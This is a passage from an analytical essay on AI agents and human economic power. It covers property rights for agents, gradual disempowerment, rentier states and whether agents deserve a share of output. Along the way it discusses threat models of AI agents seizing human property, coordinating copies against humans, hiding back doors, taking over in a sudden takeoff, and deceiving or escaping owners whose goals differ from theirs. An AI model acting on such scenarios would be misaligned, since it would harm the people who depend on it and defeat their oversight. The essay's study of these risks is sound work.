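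Their peace could thus depend on which input is scarce, which could change from decade to decade. They suggest that very capable agents might build fusion reactors and end the energy shortage. This is possible, but people would have to survive the shortage first. And even if agents kept hiring people, they might not pay them enough to live on.

### Why agents might protect owners who do no work

Assadi drops the assumption about labor and argues that humans could live entirely off their property. He compares them to the people of Alaska, whose property he values at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it all, and they would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder whether their own property would be taken next, and would stop working and investing.

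He calls secure property a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. If two friends lose each other in a railway station and can't call, both may go to the big clock, though another spot would do as well. Assadi thinks "everyone keeps what they own" works in a similar way among parties that neither love nor trust each other. He has drawn on history for support, though most of his cases involve humans of broadly similar ability. For AI agents, his argument has five steps:

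1. Agents that own things and trade with one another need other agents to respect their property.
2. Agents differ in ability, and newer ones overtake older ones, so most agents can expect to be weak or obsolete one day.
3. If strong agents take human property because humans are weak and useless, every agent learns that the weak and useless can lose what they own.
4. Weaker agents then have less reason to work and invest, or they demand higher pay for the risk.
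5. The strong agents lose more from this than they gain from human property, so they leave it alone.

The third step is the hardest to defend. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, host Daniel Filan suggested that agents could exclude anyone who produces nothing, a rule that productive agents would have no reason to worry about. Assadi replied that an agent that is productive today will eventually be obsolete and will want to keep its savings.

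Filan then imagined an economy in which top agents do 60 percent of the work, weaker agents do 40 percent, and humans do none. The top agents never become obsolete because they can always upgrade. Assadi answered that the weaker agents might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans lose everything. Filan pointed out that the top agents could take over the weaker agents' computers and run more copies of themselves, which makes conquest more tempting for AI systems than for humans. Assadi thought the weaker agents could threaten to destroy the computers, and that the economy might always need small, cheap models for simple jobs. These replies are plausible, but each makes the safety of property depend on a further condition, either that the top agents still need the weaker ones or that the weaker ones can destroy the computers before losing them.

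Filan also tested the argument against how humans treat animals. If the strong held back for fear of later being treated the same way, people who expect AI systems to surpass them would have some reason to set a good example by not eating pigs. Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than average, but that most are not. Assadi replied that pigs do not respect such a rule themselves, and that most people have never thought about future AI systems. The second reply doesn't explain the behavior of people who have thought about them for years. Filan's evidence is anecdotal, but it is a reason to doubt that a distant threat of similar treatment would have much effect.

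A few reckless agents might also lead others to stop following the rule. Filan supposed that each agent had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing something from humans, and that others would see less reason to hold back once one had done so. With 200 such agents deciding independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 percent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but thought that agents might police one another, because owners who value property rights have reason to do so.

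### Three rules that could replace it

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if agents would gain by switching to another rule. He considers three alternatives: property rights for a single superintelligent system, for agents with superhuman skill at coordination, and for AI systems as such.

Assadi's argument requires AI progress to be gradual, because a single system that outgrew the rest of the world within days would have no trading partners to frighten. If progress is gradual, agents would enter the economy while they still needed people for some tasks, and would build up savings under human property law. By the time human labor was obsolete, they would have too much invested under that law to discard it.

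Assadi estimates the chance of a sudden takeoff using a growth model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. Its key number, *r*, is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Improvements accelerate if *r* is above 1 and peter out if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has recently exceeded 1 in AI. But he expects research to yield less in a sudden takeoff, because AI systems would be working with a fixed stock of chips and would have to generate their own data. He therefore puts the chance of a takeoff at 5 to 10 percent, a personal estimate based on what he calls noisy data. He concedes that property rights would offer little protection if one happened.

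Agents that could coordinate perfectly would not need property law to settle who gets what, so they could take human property without fearing one another. Assadi doubts that agents could coordinate this well, because the two problems from the theory of war would apply to them too. An agent's neural network is too opaque for others to read the agent's intentions reliably. Agents might jointly build a "treaty bot," an AI system that enforces their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. Assadi also denies that a large gap in sophistication is dangerous in itself, since Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on the beach but doesn't seize his cart.

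Filan thought there might be further leaps in coordination, comparable to the invention of language, such as accurately simulating a partner before making a deal. Assadi replied that some useful agents would probably miss each leap and would have the same fear of being robbed next. Copies may be a more immediate problem. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies with identical goals, if they can coordinate, are best described as one decision-maker. If nearly all agents were copies of three or four models, the many fearful owners in Assadi's argument would be reduced to three or four parties, which might easily agree to rob humans.

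Assadi asks why agents would uphold property rights for AI systems only, when they could form many coalitions of humans and AI systems. He thinks humans would make the division between AI systems and humans the obvious one by denying rights to all AI systems, which would give agents a common cause.

This answers only part of the objection. A seizure from everyone who was unproductive would alarm agents, since they may become obsolete themselves, but a seizure from humans alone might not, since agents will never be human. Present law already does the reverse by letting owners keep everything that agents earn, and human investors do not feel less secure as a result. Agents would find it harder to single out humans if both groups owned shares in the same companies, because robbing one would then damage the other. They would also have to agree on how to divide whatever they took. Both obstacles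 are stronger if humans and agents have been doing business together for a long time, which is another reason Assadi's argument needs gradual progress.

On the AXRP podcast, Assadi put the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at around 5 to 10 percent if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. In either case, he expects AI systems to end up with most of the world's property, because they will earn more than humans and invest their earnings. But he thinks the law can protect what people already own.

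### Agents with unusual goals

Barnett, who is hopeful about trade between people and AI systems, makes a broader case for legal freedoms in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. An agent whose goals differ from its owner's has a reason to deceive the owner or escape if it has no lawful way to pursue those goals. Letting it choose its work, keep its pay and spend it as it likes gives it a peaceful alternative. Barnett also gives moral reasons, but this argument does not depend on agents having feelings.

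Steady wages are useful for any goal that money can serve, and Assadi thinks that even an AI system that wants only paperclips might prefer them to a revolution that could fail. Property rights also make punishment possible, because a court can fine an agent that has savings, as it fines a corporation.

Money cannot satisfy every goal. An agent might want to abolish private property, or might want people to suffer. Assadi conceded that property rights would not restrain an agent with the goals of a serial killer, though he thinks people who worry about AI usually discuss other kinds of goals. Filan suggested that teaching AI systems about human values might make them more likely to hate humans, since a system with random goals would have no particular interest in humans. Assadi called this plausible but did not believe it, because he thinks alignment is working so far.

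It is also unclear who would pay to build agents that are free to leave with their wages. Filan wondered whether the proposal was really a way to stop AI development. Assadi answered that companies would build agents that want to repay the cost of their training, so property rights would reward companies for solving alignment. The law could also give companies a share of what their agents earn. Filan objected that a company able to make agents hand over their pay could also make them safe without property rights. Assadi agreed that his proposal would be much less useful if alignment were guaranteed to last. But he expects the values of AI systems to drift as new generations appear, and he wants property law to be in place by then. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies, and Barnett co-founded the company, so both have a commercial interest in continued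 AI development.

### Taxes that agents might tolerate

Secure property helps people who own something, but the man who lost his bookkeeping job may own nothing. He would then need a transfer paid for by taxes on agents or their owners. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argues in the first essay of his series *Classical Liberal AGI* that agents might pay such taxes without caring about him. He compares humans to retirees supported by working taxpayers. He estimates that an American with a six-figure income transfers roughly 20 percent of it to old people. Most such taxpayers would not voluntarily give that much to elderly strangers, but they pay because breaking the law or leaving a country where they are doing well would be worse.

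For the same reason, Patel thinks there is a limit. Taxpayers might leave or rebel if the rate were 99 percent or the law barred them from working, and he would not put AI systems in that position. The highest rate an agent will tolerate depends on what it would lose by leaving. If moving to a place without taxes would cut its income by 30 percent, it will accept a rate of up to 30 percent. Patel thinks leaving would be expensive at first because humans own the factories, chips and power contracts. AI systems that withdrew to build their own economy would grow more slowly than those that stayed and leased what they needed. But as agents built more of what they needed, leaving would become cheaper and they would tolerate less tax. Countries could also cut taxes to attract them, unless governments agreed on a minimum rate.

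Patel argues that if Peru wanted a deal with China, it would look for terms that rewarded China for keeping the deal and penalized it for breaking it, rather than try to make every future Chinese leader love Peru. This is sensible advice for a country that has something to offer or withhold, but it leaves open what humans could offer or withhold once agents no longer needed their factories.

The comparison with retirees has a similar weakness. Workers have parents and expect to draw a pension themselves. An AI agent may become obsolete, but it will never be a retired human, and it could support a pension scheme for old AI systems that excluded people. Retirees can also vote against a government that cuts their pensions, but a reader of Patel's essay doubted that humans would keep such political power for long after losing their economic power.

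## The view that economic dependence would cost humans their share

On a more pessimistic view, humans could lose their share of output even if every agent were obedient and nobody broke the law. Governments and firms treat people fairly well partly because they need them, and they might stop once AI systems could do the work. Some people hope to protect humans' share by making agents care about humans, and others by giving agents reasons to obey the law, but on this view neither may be enough.

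Workers' wages are useful to the government because it taxes them and so gets back part of what it spent on the workers' schooling and health. Once agents do the bookkeeping and the policing, workers still have a vote, but they have little else that powerful people need.

The most detailed version of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They distinguish two ways in which people keep large institutions working for them. One is deliberate, as when people vote or boycott a company. The other is that the institutions cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the second because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. They expect it to disappear roughly as follows:

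1. Agents become cheaper and better than people at most work, and firms that keep employing people lose business to firms that don't.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI systems. Most people have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments collect more tax from AI companies and less from workers, so they gain less from a healthy and educated population.
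4. AI systems replace officials, police and soldiers, and governments no longer need large numbers of people to go along with their orders.
5. Strikes and protests lose their force. People then receive services and transfers only through goodwill, or through laws that they can no longer defend.

Some pressure toward the first step already exists. An employer must pay a human worker the minimum wage and often social security contributions, but owes nothing comparable for an agent. Expectations can also speed up automation. Students who think bookkeeping will disappear won't train for it, and the resulting shortage of bookkeepers gives firms another reason to automate.

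The second step had not happened when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. They report that labor's share of US output had stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. A critical comment under Patel's essay uses this fact against his observation that American institutions from the 1780s still manage to govern Apple. The commenter argues that the government has needed working people as a power base throughout that time, so its success with Apple is little evidence about a future in which it doesn't need them.

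Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because agents outbid them for land and energy, or because firms stop maintaining the supply chains that human life depends on.

### Governments that live on oil

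Some governments already get most of their income from sources that their citizens do not produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of the usual examples depend on oil revenue.

In his December 2024 essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf Laine argues that since the industrial revolution, governments have had unusually good reasons to educate people and leave them free, because doing so made a country stronger than its rivals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, would remove those reasons if it replaced labor. The essay later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, a series by Laine and Luke Drago that compares AI with oil. A government with oil to sell gains little from better schools, and may build only what it needs to get the oil to port. A government that lived on taxes from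 a few AI companies would have similar incentives.

But oil states have treated their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014 and had each been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use by the token (the small unit of text a language model processes), claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

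Eibl and Hertog think rulers decide how much to share by judging what threatens their rule. If so, even Oman's example is of limited comfort, because a sultan who fears a revolt has reason to build clinics, but a government with reliable AI police might not fear one. Norway is a more hopeful case because it was already a democracy when it found oil, so its voters could insist on a share. Researchers also disagree about how general the problem is. Most published studies find that resource wealth damages politics, but some credible ones find no effect, or an effect only under certain conditions.

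### How losses in one area spread to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. Voters might then fail to protect workers, and public opinion might fail to restrain the government.

On this view, redistribution solves an economic problem by making people rely more on the state, just when the state has less reason to serve them. Suppose the government taxes AI companies to pay the man's rent. He no longer depends on an employer, but he now depends on a government that does not need his taxes. Officials also gain power over him, because they could make him homeless by stopping the payment.

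Their argument about culture is more speculative. Customs and ideologies have always needed living people to carry them, so the ones that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems could spread an idea and act on it without human followers, which would weaken this limit on harmful ideas. Culture also shapes what people want, so if AI systems made most of what people read and watched, people might come to accept a smaller role. The commenter under Patel's essay thinks this is likely, and that humans would let themselves be talked into giving up control.

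Davidson, who co-wrote the growth model that Assadi used, doubts this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls rough notes, he argues that people with most of the money would still decide what culture to pay for. He adds that they would see that those who fell for harmful ideas were doing badly, and would imitate others instead. Kulveit answered that influence doesn't require wealth, citing people in India and Pakistan who have little money but run anonymous accounts that affect American political debate. His example shows that the rich can lose control of culture, but not that culture would turn against humans in general.

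### Whether owning capital would be enough

If the man owned shares in the companies that run the agents, he would not need a wage or a monthly payment from the state. Beren Millidge accepts that owning shares could make people comfortable, but argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that it would not keep them in control of the economy.

One reason is that different kinds of capital become valuable over time. Landowners started the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost their dominance to factory owners. Investors can try to avoid this by diversifying, but index funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth in a period of upheaval comes from new ones. A participant who answered Davidson on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the US and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

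Millidge also thinks that independent agents would gradually build up their own capital, because owners could not charge each agent the most it was willing to pay. Suppose humans own all the computers, and one agent would pay $10 an hour for a machine while another would pay $6. An owner who can't tell them apart may charge both $6, and the first agent keeps $4 an hour. It can invest that money and later buy its own machine.

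Small leaks of this kind add up. If newcomers take a fraction *q* of all capital in each round of growth, the original owners' share after *n* rounds is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If the original owners' share of capital falls by 1 percent a round, it halves in 69 rounds. Millidge thinks newcomers probably take more than half of new value in practice. If the original owners' share halved each round, they would have about a thousandth of all capital after ten rounds.

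Owners can get richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. If the economy doubles in each round and newcomers take 10 percent, the original owners have only about 35 percent of it after ten rounds. But the economy is then 1,024 times as large, so they are about 357 times richer. They can buy far more of whatever agents can make, but they are less able to buy land, because others now hold most of the money to bid for it.

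Finally, owners often have little control over what they own. Managers know a business better than its shareholders and pay more attention to it, and shareholders would find companies run by agents even harder to supervise. A commenter on *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, worries that some owners could make law and finance so complex that others lost out "by due process rather than violence." This would be a problem for Assadi, who relies on agents' fear that open robbery would make all property insecure, because a loss that looks lawful might not alarm them.

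Despite his bleak title, Millidge thinks people would probably live much better than they do now, that the change could take many decades, and that human political power would outlast human economic power. To prevent the change, he would stop anyone from creating populations of agents that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. Salib, Goldstein and Assadi would instead give such agents legal rights.

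### How agents would come to have money

Davidson mainly objects that agents need some way to acquire wealth before they can displace human owners. If they earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition does not force owners to give up this income, because an owner can let an agent run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. This is a good reply to Millidge's argument about leaks, which assumes that agents can keep what they save, although present law does not allow them to.

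Agents that did earn wages might still be unable to save. Suppose an agent costs $1 an hour to run and earns $5. More copies will enter the market until the wage falls to little more than $1, and each copy will then spend nearly everything it earns on computing power. Humans would hold almost all the money available to spend on other things, so the economy would still mainly serve them. If agents did earn more than this, Davidson adds, governments could tax their income at over 50 percent and give the proceeds to people.

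A commenter on Davidson's notes objected that companies also face competition, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that agents' wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs, but expected them to come close. Even agents without savings could compete with people for electricity, because electricity is part of their running costs. Davidson would reply that the agents use it to produce things for human customers, but a person without money could still lose his heating to agents working for someone else.

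Kulveit replied that both property and taxes depend on the state, so people would have to rely on the state more than they do now. Davidson did not see why, since people's wealth already depends on it completely. Kulveit's side answered that a worker who loses his savings can go on earning, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Kulveit's side has the stronger argument, because wages are a kind of insurance against bad government, and people who lived entirely on dividends or transfers would no longer have it.

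### Whether anyone would stay in charge

Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. He expects a small number of owners, executives and officials to remain in control, unless AI systems turn out to have goals of their own. With truthful AI advisers, these people would see the danger coming, and they would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

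Kulveit thinks this overestimates the power of the people at the top, who often serve an institution more than they direct it. The British tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how the government spends it. One reader objected that English kings lost their powers through rebellion and execution, which looks more like violent takeover than gradual loss. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested a less dramatic route, in which leaders knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for leaving everything to their AI systems afterward. Competitors might then have to accept similar bargains to keep up.

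The man has little reason to care who wins this argument, because he has lost his leverage in either case.

### What would happen to existing fortunes

Laine expects capital to matter more than it does now. He argues that talent is surprisingly hard to buy, and gives the example of Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which had far more funding than SpaceX for most of its history and still fell behind. By contrast, anyone who can afford the chips can run copies of an excellent AI engineer. People who start rich could then buy results more easily than ever, while a talented person without money would have no way to rise.

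This seems to contradict Millidge, but the two are mostly discussing different comparisons. Laine is concerned with rich and poor humans, and Millidge with humans and AI systems. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains Laine's result by supposing that everyone has equally good AI investment advice, so that all fortunes grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep increasing instead. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, they draw on the economist Thomas Piketty, who found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. The disagreement is largely about who would earn the best return:

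| Assumption | Effect on fortunes that exist at the start |
|---|---|
| All capital earns the same return and owners save at the same rate | Their relative sizes stay fixed |
| Large fortunes earn more, or their owners save more | The largest take a growing share |
| New companies or self-owning agents earn more | All of them lose share, though they may still grow |

AI advisers might remove the advantage large funds get from hiring better managers, but not the advantage they get from access to private deals, so the second assumption seems more plausible than the first. None of the three helps a person who owns nothing. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people who had little savings when AI took their jobs could not support themselves afterward.

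### Acting before the leverage is gone

Voters still have leverage and could use it to secure a lasting claim on output. Laine considers democracy the best safeguard and wants people to lock in the benevolence of the state while they can, but he notes that only about 13 percent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. *Position* likewise recommends passing token taxes before governments lose their incentive to do so. Davidson sees less urgency because he thinks the process would be gradual, so people could watch it happen and respond better later with help from AI systems.

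Waiting is risky because people may not notice the harm until it is too late to do anything about it. They have the most leverage when few have lost their jobs, which is also when few voters see a reason to act. A government that needs its citizens today can promise to support them permanently, but it may have no reason to keep that promise once it no longer needs them. Rivals whose relative strength is changing face the same problem.

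Voters could make the promise harder to break. Davidson suggests that governments give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then live on income from their own property, and a hostile government would have to expropriate millions of owners to cut them off. Arbel and colleagues offer a less durable protection. Asked whether the AI-run companies they propose would speed up disempowerment, they answer that governments can redistribute income to people who lose their jobs and address other losses of power through politics. This assumes that politics would still work for those people.

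Voters' control today is easy to exaggerate. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* notes that in a liberal democracy even a majority cannot reliably make a company turn off a particular data center, because of legal protections. The same protections would defend the man's shares.

### Grievance on the human side

This process could occur without agents resenting anything, but people who lost their livelihoods might resent it a great deal. Their resentment would matter most after they had lost their wages but while they could still vote and governments still relied on human police. Voters could then impose very high taxes on agents, ban them from some jobs or seize the servers they run on. Owners who expected this would have a reason to weaken voters first or move their agents abroad. The most serious conflict might therefore come before agents did most of the work.

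*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that progress in AI will continue without interruption while people lose power. Voters angry about their worsening position might well interrupt that progress, which could stop the disempowerment.

People might not notice that they were losing influence, or might not mind. Laine notes that most of the feudal underclass accepted the social order because of their culture. Davidson, trying to make the strongest case for a view he doubts, imagines people who prefer AI assistants that flatter them and play down what is being lost. A calm public would therefore be weak evidence that people had kept their influence. Some people would also have good reasons to be calm. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the LessWrong version of Millidge's essay, thinks that a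 peaceful loss of power need not be bad, and Davidson thinks that trustworthy AI systems could make many decisions better than people do. People who care mainly about their standard of living may accept an arrangement that people who care about self-government find intolerable.

### What would count as evidence

A large fall in labor's share of income would show that production depended less on human work, but not that governments treated people worse as a result, which is the view's more distinctive claim. Tax data could help test that claim. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and 6.5 percent in the United States. If AI caused the corporate share to rise sharply in some countries, and those countries then cut schooling, health care or civil liberties more than similar countries did, the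 view would gain strong support. If they maintained generous transfers for decades, that would count heavily against it.

Kulveit and colleagues would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision and how complex legislation becomes. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that figures on AI use can mislead. For example, a programmer who has AI write all her code may have more control over her work than before. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with users.

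*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace and raises the wages of workers it assists. A tax on the second group can compensate the first and leave everyone better off. The necessary rate starts at zero and rises as the replaced workers' wages fall. The model shows that there would be enough money for compensation, but it assumes that the government will collect it. The tax also falls on workers, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cautions that taxes on labor may no longer reduce inequality effectively under mass automation.

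*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which AI takes over tasks in private firms and public services. It assumes a fixed workforce and a labor market that clears, so displaced workers move to other tasks and nobody becomes unnecessary. To test the pessimistic view, a model would have to drop that assumption and let the government's generosity depend on how much labor, revenue and obedience it still needed from its people.

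## Whether AI agents should have economic claims at all

A government could stop the leaks of capital that Millidge describes by banning agents from owning anything. The man who lost his bookkeeping job would then never have to bid against an agent spending its own money. But if an agent has interests of its own, or has earned a share, the ban would be unjust to it.

### The case for agents without accounts

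In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the roboticist Joanna Bryson argues that people should build, sell and legally treat robots, which she defines to include software assistants, as slaves. By "slaves" she means servants that are owned but are not people. She thinks servants are useful as long as nobody dehumanizes a person to get them, and that a machine can be a servant without being a person.

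She starts from the fact that people choose machines' goals. A robot cannot be frustrated unless somebody gives it goals it cannot reach, and even then its builders can have it treat failure as a planning problem instead of a source of distress. A bookkeeping agent built this way would lose the plot of land to the man and look for another site.

In a 2016 update to her blog post *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), Bryson agreed that nobody should own a moral subject, meaning a being to whom we have obligations. But she expects people to own whatever they manufacture, so she concludes that they should not manufacture moral subjects. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she adds that societies determine the moral status of AI, because they construct both the machines and the ethical rules. She therefore thinks builders have a duty to make machines to which nobody owes anything. In her view, they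 should back up a robot's memory continuously and mass-produce its body, so that no one hesitates over whether to save a robot or a human from a fire. She still holds this position, as the title of *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026) shows.

She also worries that people will spend money and attention on machines that cannot benefit from them, and that companies will blame machines for their own decisions. Brakel (2026) develops the worry about blame in *Should AIs be people too?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. A firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm would avoid, and let it fail when something went wrong. Brakel also doubts that fines or the threat of being switched off would deter an AI system as punishment deters a person. Arbel and colleagues think fines would work on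 any agent that needs money for its goals. They are probably right about agents with stable goals, but those agents are the most likely to compete with the man for land.

The public mostly agrees with Bryson. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 percent of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 percent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The question did not separate the right to hold a bank account from the right to vote, so the poll gives little evidence of what voters think about narrower rights.

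### The dispute this leaves among humans

Present law already treats agents as property, so they can't claim what they produce, but this doesn't determine how the output is divided among people. Suppose that 100 people each produce 2 units a year, and that agents produce another 9,800. If one person owns all the agents, that person gets 9,802 units and the others get 2 each. If everyone owns an equal share of the agents, each person gets 100. Bryson's rule allows both distributions.

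She hopes that the number of robot owners will keep growing, so that people can spend less time on dull work, but nothing in the rule makes it grow. A government that adopted the rule would still have to decide whether to tax the owner, give everyone shares or leave the other 99 people with 2 units each. The rule does, however, prevent owners from using their agents to collect state support. If agents could claim that support, the owner of a million agents might collect a million stipends.

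### The case for agents with claims

Barnett also makes a moral case for giving agents legal freedoms. He argues that a mind's freedom should depend on what kind of mind it is, not on what it is made of. We let children grow up, gain adult freedoms and use them to become powerful, and Barnett sees no good reason to refuse the same to an equally sophisticated AI system. He leans toward preference utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the more it satisfies the preferences of those it affects. On this view, an agent with rich and coherent preferences could matter morally even if it felt no pleasure or pain, though Barnett does not think systems like GPT-4 qualify.

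Barnett imagines parents who have a child genetically engineered to serve them. The law protects the child from abuse, but if the child develops a harmless wish of its own, such as collecting paperclips, the parents may rewrite its mind. Most people would find this horrifying, and Barnett thinks many alignment researchers plan to treat AI systems similarly. Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, objects to designing AI systems for service even when they serve willingly. Bryson could agree that the child's treatment is horrifying, since a child is a moral subject. She and Barnett differ mainly over whether developers can and should avoid building machines that are moral subjects, as the child is.

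Barnett argues more for giving AI agents liberty than for giving them material support. He sees nothing inherently wrong with agents earning only enough to keep themselves running, and he would limit their freedoms where doing so improved the combined welfare of humans and AI systems. Like Millidge, he expects humans to live well on a smaller share of a much larger economy. One of his critics replies that most people alive today probably want their descendants, not machines, to control the future, and that a preference utilitarian has to count this preference too. The reply is fair, but the preference would carry less weight as agents with contrary preferences multiplied.

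In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider beings with much larger claims. These "super-beneficiaries" are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into their own well-being. A digital mind needs no housing or medicine. On fast hardware, it might live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It need not grow bored with its pleasures, as humans do, and its designers could give it preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Some of these advantages matter only on particular theories of well-being, but low living costs matter on almost any theory that gives digital minds moral status.

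### Three grounds for a share

People who say an AI agent deserves something may be appealing to what it contributes, what it needs or would benefit from, or what the parties would agree to. These grounds can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a man and an agent together produce 100 units a year, of which the agent produces 98.

If economic claims rest on **contribution**, each party gets what it produces. The man gets 2 units, and the agent gets at most 98, because its developers, its chip suppliers and the people whose writing it learned from could all claim part of that output. This principle is still dangerous for the man, because anyone who uses it to justify the agent's wages will find it hard to justify taxing those wages to pay his rent.

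**Need or welfare.** If the agent has no welfare, this ground entitles it only to what it needs to keep working, and the man can have the rest. If it does have welfare, he may get much less. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, so a government that allocated energy to support the most life would give the man none.

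**Agreement.** A fair share might be whatever the two would accept in a bargain, which depends on how each would do without a deal. Suppose the man owns the servers and could get 10 units by renting them to somebody else, while the agent could get nothing without them. Cooperation adds 90 units, and if they split the gain equally, the man gets 55. Now suppose the agent has its own servers and could produce 96 units alone, while the man could produce 2. Cooperation adds only 2 units, so an equal split of the gain leaves him with 3.

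| Ground | Man's share of 100 | Agent's share of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 2 | Up to 98 |
| Welfare, if the agent has none | Nearly all | Its running costs |
| Welfare, if the agent benefits far more from each unit | Close to 0 | Close to 100 |
| Agreement, if the man owns the servers | 55 | 45 |
| Agreement, if the agent owns the servers | 3 | 97 |

Shulman and Bostrom warn that the third ground comes "perilously close to 'might makes right.'" It also gives no guidance to people who want to help the weak regardless of bargaining power, and its generous protection of humans would end once they were no longer strong.

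Welfare is the only ground that reliably favors the man, and only if agents have no welfare or human welfare gets special weight. Shulman and Bostrom consider defending this special weight by analogy with states, which spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. They point out that people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression. The analogy may also favor some agents over some humans, since an agent that works in the man's town as an adviser or administrator might have closer ties to his neighbors than a stranger overseas does.

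### When claimants can copy themselves

Suppose that 8 billion humans and 8 trillion agents have equal shares per head. The humans' part of the total is

8 billion ÷ (8 billion + 8 trillion) ≈ 0.1%.

If yearly output is $100 trillion and is split equally, each human would receive $12,500 without the agents and about $12.50 with 8 trillion of them. The agent population could also reach that size quickly. If it started at 8 billion and doubled every month, it would pass 8 trillion in ten months.

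Output would grow as agents were copied, because agents work. If each of the 8 trillion agents produced $12,500 a year, every human could still have $12,500. Copying makes humans poorer under this rule only when the new copies claim more than they add. But if Davidson is right that copying would push agents' wages close to their running costs, later copies might add very little.

Shulman and Bostrom apply this problem to a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which people often propose as an answer to unemployment caused by AI. If agents have as strong a claim to it as humans, rapid copying could exhaust the budget. Equal payments would then be too small for a human to live on. Payments adjusted so that everybody benefited equally per dollar would go mostly to agents, because the money that buys a human one more day of life might buy a digital mind one more year.

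The result depends on who counts as a claimant. If 8 trillion copies of four models counted as four claimants, humans would get practically everything. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. Neither answer looks right for copies that start out identical and then spend years on different jobs. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that the swarm-like nature of current systems is a further reason to deny them personhood, even if they are conscious.

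### Limiting copies or making creators pay for them

Shulman and Bostrom test possible rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans in the same position. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict it, since a few enthusiasts could bankrupt the welfare system. A similar restriction on copying agents would therefore not show prejudice against machines. They suggest two forms:

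- **A quota.** The government issues a fixed number of permits for new minds. This caps the number of claimants directly, but officials then decide who gets the permits, and a country with a generous quota may attract the business.
- **A bond.** Anyone who creates a mind first sets aside enough money to support it. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and investments return 5 percent a year, the bond has to be about $175,000. Hardly anybody would then make copies casually. If running costs fell to one cent an hour, the bond would fall to about $1,750.

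A bond moves the cost from the public to the person who gains from the copy. But if the copy owns the money, the bond also makes it a rentier, which Bryson's rule would prevent.

The bond would also have to match the cost of supporting the copy. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, describes a similar problem with liability. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can spread a business over many of them, each with very little capital, which makes a minimum capital requirement per entity ineffective. Many entities also run on the same model, so one defect can make all of them cause harm at once. A public fund that insured agents against running out of money would face the same danger. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports a requirement somewhat like the bond in Delaware's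 draft law, under which an AI-run company's single member must keep it adequately capitalized. That capital is meant to cover the company's debts, not the agent's needs.

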